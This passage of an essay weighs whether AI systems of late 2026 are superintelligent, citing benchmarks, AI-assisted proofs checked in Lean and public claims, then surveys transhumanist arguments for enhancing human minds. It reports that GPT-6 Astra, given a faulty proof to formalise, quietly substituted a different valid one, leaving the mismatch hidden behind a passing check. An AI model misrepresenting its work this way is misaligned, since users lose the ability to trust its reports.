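The results should also hold outside the test. A system may do well because its training data included similar questions, or because the test leaves out what makes real work hard, such as unclear instructions. A machine with the highest mark ever on a medical exam would still have to diagnose real patients better than the best doctors.

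### Superhuman in one field

Machines have been superhuman in single fields for decades, at first by small margins. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by playing against itself, and then beat a leading program in each game. DeepMind trained a separate version for each game, so the Go version could not play chess.

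AlphaFold's predictions also proved accurate outside its developer's tests. In a 2020 competition, independent judges compared its predicted protein shapes with unpublished laboratory results, and biologists now use its predictions in their own research. But all three systems handle far too narrow a range of tasks to count as superintelligences.

### The newest general systems

General systems, which people can use for many kinds of task, come much closer to the required range. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The index combines several tests to compare models with each other, so a high rank does not show that a model is better than people.

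An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has the most striking test scores. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The current version of the set has 43 problems, so Astra missed one. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

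The people who wrote these problems had to know the answers, so a nearly perfect score shows that Astra can match specialists on questions they have already solved. It probably also shows that Astra has a wider range than any one mathematician, since few people could answer questions from so many branches of mathematics.

Astra has scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on another test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles resembling small video games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded the two scores using different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and passes information between them.

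Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which allows a fairer comparison between models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game. The higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do with its usual tools. But people can solve all of these games, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine had surpassed them.

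Astra did much worse on questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which have gone unsolved for decades. Epoch AI tested it on 68 of them with a fixed budget, and it solved 2. This shows that a score of 98% on problems with known answers is a poor guide to success in research. It doesn't show that Astra is worse than mathematicians, who have had far longer to work on Erdős's questions.

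### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that one of its systems had proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. The system consisted of many copies of an unreleased model that could run code and message each other. A group of about 10,000 copies reached the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

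People guided this work. OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group had solved a related problem. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it need not, and they passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI denies that any person or agent saw the unpublished work of Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, two mathematicians studying similar questions. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models.

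Three months later, the theorem looks sound, but the written proof is less certain. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code does not match the paper OpenAI published with it, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims". OpenAI has not claimed the prize.

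On 6 October OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of results, which suggests that most attempts failed. One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

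OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes a reply from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. His objection concerns how the model found the proofs. Anyone can check a proof in Lean without access to the model, but cannot tell from it how much help the model had.

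### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the inputs for which a certain function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes below any given point stays as close as possible to a known estimate.

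Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop and use the language, certifies the proof as correct. Unlike most company announcements, this result was tested by outsiders. Dozens of community members ran the code successfully. They also confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and passed the proof through several independent checking programs.

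Claude's share of the credit is harder to judge. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he admits he has yet to master. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Together they did something no mathematician had managed alone, but nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge's choice of approach.

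### Where the systems fall short

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a test with less favourable results, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the questions were in AI research, where companies most want their systems to do well.

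The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found, according to Outlook India, that general-purpose systems can solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still generate false information and make basic errors in projects with many steps. The report came out before GPT-6 Astra, so newer systems may make fewer such mistakes. An intellect that far exceeds people in nearly every field should not need an ordinary person to catch its basic errors, although a brilliant but careless mathematician might.

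Whether anyone has observed a superintelligence depends on the definition, and most of the demanding definitions fail on the range of tasks.

| Definition | Range of tasks required | Do the systems of December 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | overall intelligence, or one particular measure | yes, as Deep Blue already did |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | most domains | arguably, if the comparison is with average adults |
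| The general "Superhuman" level of Morris and colleagues | most cognitive tasks | not on present evidence |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | no |
| The 2025 Statement | essentially all cognitive tasks | no |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks and domains of human interest | no |
| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | no |

The required margin is less of an obstacle in mathematics than in other fields. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Mathematicians never organised such an effort on the Riemann hypothesis, but many of the best worked on it over a much longer period. One could argue that Claude and Alpöge met the standard for this one problem, although it is meant for a machine working without a human collaborator. There is no comparable evidence that a machine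 far outperforms the best people in law, negotiation or running a company.

### How would people recognise a superior mind?

Mathematics is unusual because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct with one multiplication. Lean extends this advantage to long proofs, so people who could never have found Alpöge's proof, and could not read all of it in a lifetime, can still have good reason to believe it.

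Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that AI models work very differently from Lean, the program used to check their proofs. AI models are statistical, whereas the core of Lean applies fixed logical rules literally, so using one program to check the other need not be circular. Programmers have also written versions of that core in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

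Lean can't confirm that the explanation accompanying a formal proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, while the faulty version equals −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra instead produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

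They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper claims a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. A mathematician who learned the method from the paper could not rely on the Lean check to catch an error in it.

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the Riemann proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further and denied that it was mathematics at all. Quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compared it to reaching the top of Everest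 by helicopter, which is an achievement but not mountaineering. Even if she is right, a correct proof is evidence of ability whether or not anyone learns from it.

Results that outsiders can't see provide no such evidence. In October OpenAI said that a model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee is not yet convinced that the proof is correct.

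Other fields have no equivalent of Lean, but some have slower checks. If a machine proposed a new drug, doctors could give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another. Forecasts are easy to score once the date has passed. A machine could establish a lead in these fields by being right repeatedly, though this might take years.

Political judgement is harder to test. If a machine advised a government to reject a treaty and ten years of peace followed, the treaty might have brought peace too, and nobody could check. Many governments could try the machine's advice, but their circumstances would differ. They might also disagree about whether a country that became richer but less equal was better off.

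In ethics, there may be no result that would show a machine's judgement to be superior. A machine that agreed with the wisest people about every moral question would have shown no superiority to them, and if it condemned something that nearly everyone accepts, people might reasonably think it was mistaken. People do sometimes come to recognise better moral judgement. Most now think the early opponents of slavery were right, but that view took generations to prevail. A superintelligence might explain its reasons well enough to speed this up, but it might also be good at persuading people of falsehoods.

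Tests are also running out of hard tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks to a robotics test on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79. People have to write the new questions and know how to mark the answers, so a conventional exam cannot easily measure ability beyond theirs. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because a computer can check a formal solution that no person knew in advance. Superhuman ability is therefore easiest to confirm in mathematics, but results there may be a misleading guide to other fields.

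### Claims of arrival

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model probably marks the beginning of AGI, a more modest claim than superintelligence (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". EconoTimes notes that the company published no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of such work, so the launch figures don't show whether the model meets that definition.

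Elon Musk said on 22 November that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, two days after Alpöge announced his proof. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he did not name the system he meant or offer specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots still cannot do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

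LeCun's example of driving is better than his example of robots. A robot may fail because its hands are clumsy, which would not count against its intelligence, but a computer can easily turn a steering wheel. The hard part of driving is perceiving the road and judging what other people will do. But driving is only one field, and Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, so LeCun's objection is strong only if weakness in driving indicates wider trouble with unfamiliar situations.

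Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post on the same day as Musk's that superintelligence "is arriving", and he gave an argument for the claim. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his view that models now have the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By "plumbing" he seems to have meant the technical work of connecting models to the data and tools they need. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he also expects AI to automate its own research soon, because he thinks this research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

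Recent history gives Wang some support, because success in mathematics was an early sign of progress in at least some other fields. He recalls that in December 2024 an OpenAI model began to solve the hardest problems in a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Over the next two years, AI systems became far more useful for programming and cybersecurity.

But Wang assumes that a mind able to solve the hardest problem in one field is also able to solve easier problems in others. That is a reasonable guess about a person but a less safe one about a machine, whose abilities may not be correlated as a person's are. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not do AI research well enough to satisfy the original authors, even though Wang considers such research less demanding. Those agents ran on older models, so repeating the study with the version of Claude that Alpöge used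 would test Wang's argument better.

The gaps Wang lists also matter more than he suggests. Just as a clever surgeon without know-how is not yet a good surgeon, models that still need know-how and experiments before they greatly surpass people in every field are not yet superintelligent. Wang's post is so best read as a forecast. Outlook India quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Wang's company, defining superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". No system has met that standard, which is even stricter than Bostrom's.

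## Why did transhumanists want people to become superintelligent?

Many transhumanists of the 1990s hoped to become superintelligences, whereas company leaders such as Zuckerberg talk about building one. In August 1998, Bostrom wrote in a draft FAQ entry about the movement that transhumanists "tend to want to grow into and become superintelligences themselves". The hope of becoming more than human was by then much older than the movement's use of the word "superintelligence".

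### Huxley's transhumanism

The English biologist Julian Huxley proposed the movement's name in *Transhumanism* (Huxley, 2015), a 1957 essay since reprinted in a journal. He argued that people now determine the future direction of evolution on Earth, whether they know it or not. He compared them to someone appointed managing director of the business of evolution without being asked whether they wanted the job.

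Huxley thought humanity's job was to realise its possibilities as fully as it could. He believed that even the most fortunate people lived far below their capacity, and that most developed only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual powers. His remedies included better education, less depressing towns and a policy to slow population growth. He also wanted people to learn techniques of spiritual experience, the way they learn dancing or tennis. He did not mention computers, drugs or implants.

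Someone who benefited from all this would be an unusually well-developed human being, still far short of Bostrom's threshold. Huxley's formula was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". But he also expected a new kind of existence, as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human whose brain was roughly a quarter smaller than ours. The better schools and towns he proposed seem unlikely to produce so large a change.

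### More and the Extropians

The British philosopher Max More wanted people to change biologically as well. In a 1990 essay, he defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to use science and technology to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". *What is Transhumanism?*, an introduction on the movement's website, quotes the full definition, and More repeats it in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*.

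Max More led the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a term coined for the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) described humans as a transitional stage between their animal ancestors and a posthuman future, which conflicts with Huxley's idea of "man remaining man". More wanted people to use neurochemical enhancers, computers and eventually technology built into themselves, and to live indefinitely.

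Max More's leading principle was "perpetual progress", which included seeking more intelligence and wisdom without end. Someone who accepted it would have no reason to stop at Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence, since any fixed level of intelligence would be another limit to overcome.

But the *Principles* express an attitude more than they argue for it, and More said he did not present them as absolute truths. They barely explain what is wrong with being content with human intelligence.

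### Superintelligence enters the vocabulary

In April 1998, Bostrom announced on a transhumanist mailing list the first version of a joint declaration. His announcement, *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), defines transhumanism as the philosophy that "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". That July, he posted a list of questions for the FAQ and credited Michael Nielsen with suggesting several, including the one on superintelligence.

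Bostrom answered in August, describing two ways transhumanists hoped to become superintelligent. They might augment their brains gradually, first with drugs, mental techniques and wearable computers, and later with implants. Or they might upload their minds, which means becoming whole-brain emulations.

The word did not yet have a settled meaning, even in Bostrom's own writing. The August entry covers "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry", but in another introduction from 1998, also called *What is Transhumanism?*, he defined superintelligence as a form of artificial intelligence, which meant that a person would have to become artificial before they could become superintelligent.

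Bostrom (2003) revised the FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association. He and David Pearce had founded the association in 1998, according to a note to *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), a French translation of the Transhumanist Declaration. The revised FAQ still has a question on superintelligence, but it uses the word "posthuman" for what transhumanists want to become. According to the FAQ, many transhumanists yearn for intellectual heights "as far above any current human genius as humans are above other primates". A posthuman might be an augmented person, an upload or a wholly synthetic AI that had never been human.

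*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is more restrained. The version adopted in 2009 by the association's successor, Humanity+, expresses the hope of overcoming "cognitive shortcomings" but never mentions superintelligence, so a reader could support all of it while wanting only a better memory. The 2002 version had included posthuman minds among those whose wellbeing matters, but the 2009 version refers to "modified life forms" instead.

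| Text | Hope for the human mind | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley, 1957 | full use of capacities that most people leave undeveloped | education, better surroundings, spiritual techniques |
| More, 1998 | more intelligence, without end | drugs, computers, technology built into people |
| Bostrom's FAQ entry, 1998 | superintelligence | gradual augmentation or uploading |
| Bostrom's revised FAQ, 2003 | an intellect far above any human genius | genetic engineering, nanotechnology, drugs, brain interfaces, uploading |
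| Baily and colleagues, 2009 version | freedom from cognitive shortcomings | techniques that assist memory, concentration and mental energy |

### Bostrom's case for posthuman minds

Bostrom gave his fullest argument for the posthuman ideal in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008). He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. These capacities were the ability to stay healthy and active, to think, and to enjoy life and respond to it with fitting emotions.

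By this definition, someone who was still vigorous at 170 would be posthuman even with an average mind. An argument for becoming posthuman is therefore not always an argument for becoming superintelligent, which requires a large lead in nearly every field of thought. Bostrom asked only whether a posthuman life could be good for the person living it, and whether it could be good for people like us to become posthuman. He set aside the cost, the danger and the effects on society.

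Bostrom's main argument about thinking starts from people who are already gifted. He saw no sign that mental ability loses value as people gain more of it, the way a hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager as other people to become more musical. Fame and money may explain some of this, so he imagined people in solitary confinement for life, with books and instruments but no audience. He guessed that the most talented would still work at least as hard as the others to improve. He argued that if more ability is worth having at every level within the human range, it would be strange for further gains to lose their value exactly at the human limit.

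Bostrom acknowledged that this argument rests on anecdotes and a guess. He also noted that some people may have become gifted because they wanted the ability so much, in which case their eagerness is weak evidence of its value to anyone else. The value of greater ability might also shrink gradually beyond the human range, until a further gain was no longer worth an operation.

Bostrom also based an argument on how little we know, comparing humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something of great value. Similarly, he argued, a posthuman could have many more kinds of thought and experience than we can, and it would be surprising if all the best ones were among the few available to us.

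But a large territory contains more deserts as well as more forests, and Bostrom granted that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The analogy therefore supports exploring more strongly than it supports moving. An explorer can also walk back to the valley, but people who had rebuilt their own brains might be unable to return, or might no longer want to.

We cannot easily say what the unexplored goods would be, since by assumption we cannot experience them. Bostrom compared our position to that of children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love. A more concrete example is the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relies on a computer to check a very large number of cases. A mathematician with a much larger working memory might grasp the whole proof at once. Someone who loves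 mathematics could reasonably want that ability for its own sake, even though a computer program confirmed in 2005 that the theorem is true.

### Kurzweil's merger

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to become superintelligent for a more practical reason. He expected machines to surpass us and thought we could keep up by joining with them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach the human level by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He kept both dates in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024).

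Kurzweil expected robots about the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect neurons to computers elsewhere. He based his hopes on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which people use for language and abstract thought. Our ancestors' neocortex grew larger, and language, art and science eventually followed. Kurzweil argued that artificial layers could extend it again, this time without the skull limiting its size. In the 2024 book, he expected this merger with computers to make human intelligence millions of times greater by 2045.

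The artificial part would soon do most of the thinking. Suppose its capacity starts out equal to the brain's and doubles every year, while the brain's stays the same. After ten years, the brain would supply less than a thousandth of the total. Kurzweil accepted that the artificial part would dominate, but he still considered the result human because human civilisation had produced it.

That sense of "human" is very broad, since it would also cover a machine that had never been connected to anyone. A person who wants to be superintelligent presumably wants to be more than a thousandth of a superintelligence. Kurzweil's argument also requires the connection to improve thinking itself, and Bostrom doubted that any interface could do this without replacing most of the brain.

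### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

David Pearce also hopes people will become superintelligent, but he rejects the usual meaning of the word. He thinks most writers mean something like an enormous IQ, and that IQ tests leave out much of what minds do, including understanding how other people feel. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would be superhuman at solving problems and at seeing the world from the point of view of every being that can feel. He wants it to come with lasting happiness and a very long life.

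Bostrom's 1998 definition included wisdom and social skills, so Pearce's complaint does not fully apply to him. The larger difference is that Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, while Pearce also requires conscious experience. A machine that comforted the bereaved better than any human but felt nothing could pass Bostrom's test for social skill, though Pearce would say it did not know what grief was. He also doubts that a digital computer could ever have a unified conscious mind, so he expects superintelligence to come from improved human beings.

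Pearce's emphasis on wellbeing addresses something missing from the case for higher intelligence, because highly intelligent people can still be miserable. He proposes redesigning human biology so that people move between degrees of happiness instead of between pleasure and pain. If present moods ran from −10 to +10, future ones might run from +70 to +100. People would still feel worse when something went wrong, so they could learn from their mistakes. In his 2008 essay, Bostrom treats this arrangement as a possibility for minds unlike ours.

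Pearce believes that a mind which fully grasped everyone's suffering would want to relieve it. But people can understand suffering without wanting to relieve it. A skilled torturer knows very well what hurts. Pearce could reply that the torturer only infers the victim's pain and would stop if he felt it as his own. That may be true of a human torturer, but another mind that found the shared pain unbearable might switch off the sharing instead of helping the victim.

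Pearce's new definition also does not make powerful machines any safer. A machine that outperformed people at nearly everything and did not care about them would not count as a superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous.

### Would the enhanced person still be you?

Someone who hopes to benefit from becoming superintelligent has to survive the change. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive Kurzweil's merger. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines a view accepted by many who hope to upload their minds, that a person is a pattern of information in the brain. If that is right, a large enough change to the pattern would end the person, and radical enhancement would change it a great deal.

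She also asks what would happen if technicians uploaded someone without destroying the brain. The upload and the original would have the same pattern, but they would be two people, and after a day apart they would have different memories. Sharing a pattern therefore can't be enough to make the upload the same person. Kurzweil had noticed this problem and favoured replacing the brain gradually, so that no second person exists. This avoids making a copy, but it doesn't show how much the pattern can change before the original person is gone.

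The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar treated uploading as a wager in *Humanity's End* (2010). If Searle is right that running a program is not enough for a mind, people who upload die and leave a mindless imitation. If he is wrong, they gain speed and perhaps a longer life. Agar argued that healthy people with good medicine available have too much to lose to take the risk. His argument is less persuasive for a dying person, who has little to lose, and it does not apply to someone who improves a living brain.

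Transhumanists had thought about identity before these books appeared. Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* notes that More wrote his 1995 doctoral dissertation on identity, continuity and transformation. Bostrom gave a detailed answer in 2008, listing conditions under which the case for survival would be strongest:

- the change adds abilities without removing old ones
- it happens gradually
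- the person freely and competently chooses each step
- the person can still use the old abilities from time to time
- old memories and many basic desires remain
- many old relationships continue
- the change fits the person's own life story

He did not think that every condition had to hold, since we do not apply such a strict standard to emigration or religious conversion.

He also compared enhancement with growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental abilities than they had as an infant, and may remember nothing of infancy. Under a generous standard of identity, the adult is still the same person, so a person could also survive becoming posthuman. A strict standard would mean that growing up destroys identity too, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

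This is a strong reply, because growing from a speechless infant into a physicist is as large a change as most of those that transhumanists propose. But infants have no careers, friendships or convictions to lose. An adult who outgrew all of these might survive in the same sense as the infant did and still lose most of what made survival worth wanting. Bostrom's conditions about desires and relationships would prevent this, but a superintelligent person might find those conditions hard to meet, because friends from before the change might seem to them much as toddlers seem to us.

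Agar also argued that some of what people rightly value depends on the kind of being they are. We admire a marathon runner even though a car is faster, partly because we know what running is like for a human body. Bostrom considered a similar objection, that a clover gains nothing by becoming a rhododendron. But people, unlike clovers, can have ambitions beyond their present abilities. A physicist who has failed for forty years to understand gravity has a human reason to want a better mind, even if that mind would eventually lose interest in some human pleasures.

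### The reversal test

Some critics of enhancement accept that people would survive it but expect bad results. People made more intelligent might get bored more easily, compete more fiercely or invent more destructive weapons. If only some could afford the treatment, they might oppress the rest. Other critics see no benefit if everyone gains equally. The bioethicist Søren Holm, for example, asked what status Oxford would have if everybody could go there.

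In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many of these judgements reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it is how things already are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they already had and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. Among those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

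The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Applied to intelligence, it has four steps.

1. Ask the critic whether a small increase in people's intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. If the answer is yes, ask whether a small decrease would make things better.
3. If the critic says that a decrease would be worse too, the critic is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, a peak from which a small step in either direction leads downhill.
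4. Ask for a reason. Most possible levels are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If the critic has no good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

The test shifts the burden of proof to critics, who can sometimes meet it. Bostrom and Ord discuss a proposal to make everyone four inches taller. Doors, cars and clothes fit people of our present height, so making people taller or shorter would be costly and bring no obvious benefit. It would therefore be reasonable to prefer our present height.

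"The Reversal Test" considers four arguments for keeping human intelligence at its present level. A critic might say that evolution has already found the best level, but evolution favoured reproduction over happiness, and it shaped us for an environment where food was scarce and nobody needed to read. Adjusting would be disruptive, since schools would need new lessons, but the disruption would happen once and the benefits would last. Enhancement is risky, but it might also help people prevent pandemics and other disasters. Some philosophers also think we have no duty to create happier people in place of those who would otherwise exist. Even so, people alive now could benefit from being more intelligent themselves, or from having more capable doctors.

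Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to answer all such defences at once. In its scenario, a chemical that causes mild brain damage has entered the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should use it. Years later, the chemical begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than before the accident.

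Nearly everyone would say that the population should not poison the water again to stay as it is. But that means accepting permanently higher intelligence, which is the same result as using the therapy when there was no poison. Someone who opposes the therapy in the ordinary case has to explain why the history makes such a difference. One possible reply comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who suggested in another context that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. This is a reason for caution about replacing human nature, but few people would think it strong enough to justify poisoning the water.

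The test is much less helpful for superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that its result becomes less definite for very large changes, because a wider range is more likely to contain a peak. Suppose that society would do best if the average person had an IQ of 130 by today's standard. Raising the average from 100 to 110 would be an improvement, and the test would rightly expose the bias of anyone who opposed it. Raising it to 200 would go far past the peak and might leave people worse off than they are now.

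They suggest repeating the story, with a new poison and a new therapy each time, until people are far more intelligent than they are today, and then asking at which point anyone should have refused. This is a difficult question for critics who would accept every small step. But the more often the story repeats, the less anyone knows about the people it describes, so a critic could honestly say that we can't yet judge where to stop. The case for modest cognitive enhancement is therefore much stronger than the case for superintelligence.

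### Designing children

Some objections to enhancing children are not about consequences, so the test does not address them. They matter here because choosing or editing embryos is the most plausible way to produce a much better human mind.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that people must be able to see themselves as shaping their own lives. Children can reject what their parents teach them, but a child whose parents chose its genes can't argue with the choice or undo it. He thought this would damage the equality between generations. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can assume the child would agree.

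A defender of enhancement can answer that intelligence is useful in almost any life, so it doesn't commit a child to the parents' plan the way genes for unusual height might commit a child to basketball. Habermas doubted that parents could know even that intelligence would be useful to their child. An excellent memory usually helps, but it may harm someone with terrible things to remember. Still, parents who leave their child's genes to chance also impose genes that the child didn't choose.

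The American philosopher Michael Sandel agreed, for that reason, that the child's autonomy is not the main problem. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), he objected to the attitude of parents who try to master the mystery of birth. He thought parents should accept children as gifts and remain open to the "unbidden", meaning what they did not ask for. He believed this habit also helps people be humble about their talents and support those with fewer.

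Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to this argument by asking whether parents should have less control over their children than they do now. Sandel seems to think they should, since he also criticises parents who push their children too hard at school and in sport. Bostrom and Ord therefore concede that his view may pass the test. But Sandel gives no reason to oppose higher intelligence in itself. If an adult chose to take a safe drug that raised intelligence, no parent would be controlling anyone, and Sandel would have to rely on his wider worries about the drive for mastery.

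### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who has children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Huxley attacked Nazi racial theory in the 1930s, but he had been a committed eugenicist since his youth and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In his 1957 essay, he wrote that "quality of people, not mere quantity" must be the aim, although the policy he proposed in that sentence was to slow population growth.

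The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that transhumanism is a later form of eugenics, and that the race to build AGI inherits its ideals. Huxley's role is weak evidence that those ideals have continued. Scientists routinely use the statistical idea of correlation without sharing the politics of Francis Galton, who developed it and also coined the word "eugenics". More and Bostrom also took the movement in a direction that Huxley's essay does not mention. The charge is stronger when applied to the assumption that people with better minds are worth more, which may have survived.

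Bostrom explicitly considers humans and posthumans to have the same moral status, which he distinguishes from how well a life goes for the person living it. A society that included posthumans might still ignore this distinction, because people who found their unenhanced neighbours slow and dull could be tempted to treat them as less important.

The usual reply to the charge of eugenics is that transhumanists want people to choose, whereas eugenic governments forced them. Max More opposed coercion and wanted individuals to decide whether and how to change. Baily and colleagues favour "wide personal choice" over techniques for improving memory and concentration, and Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) holds that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their children.

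A parent's choice is very different from a compulsory operation, and a policy that lets people refuse avoids the worst crime of the old eugenics. But personal choice is a better argument for enhancing adults than for enhancing embryos. The 2009 declaration's list includes "reproductive choice technologies", which parents would use to change their children rather than themselves.

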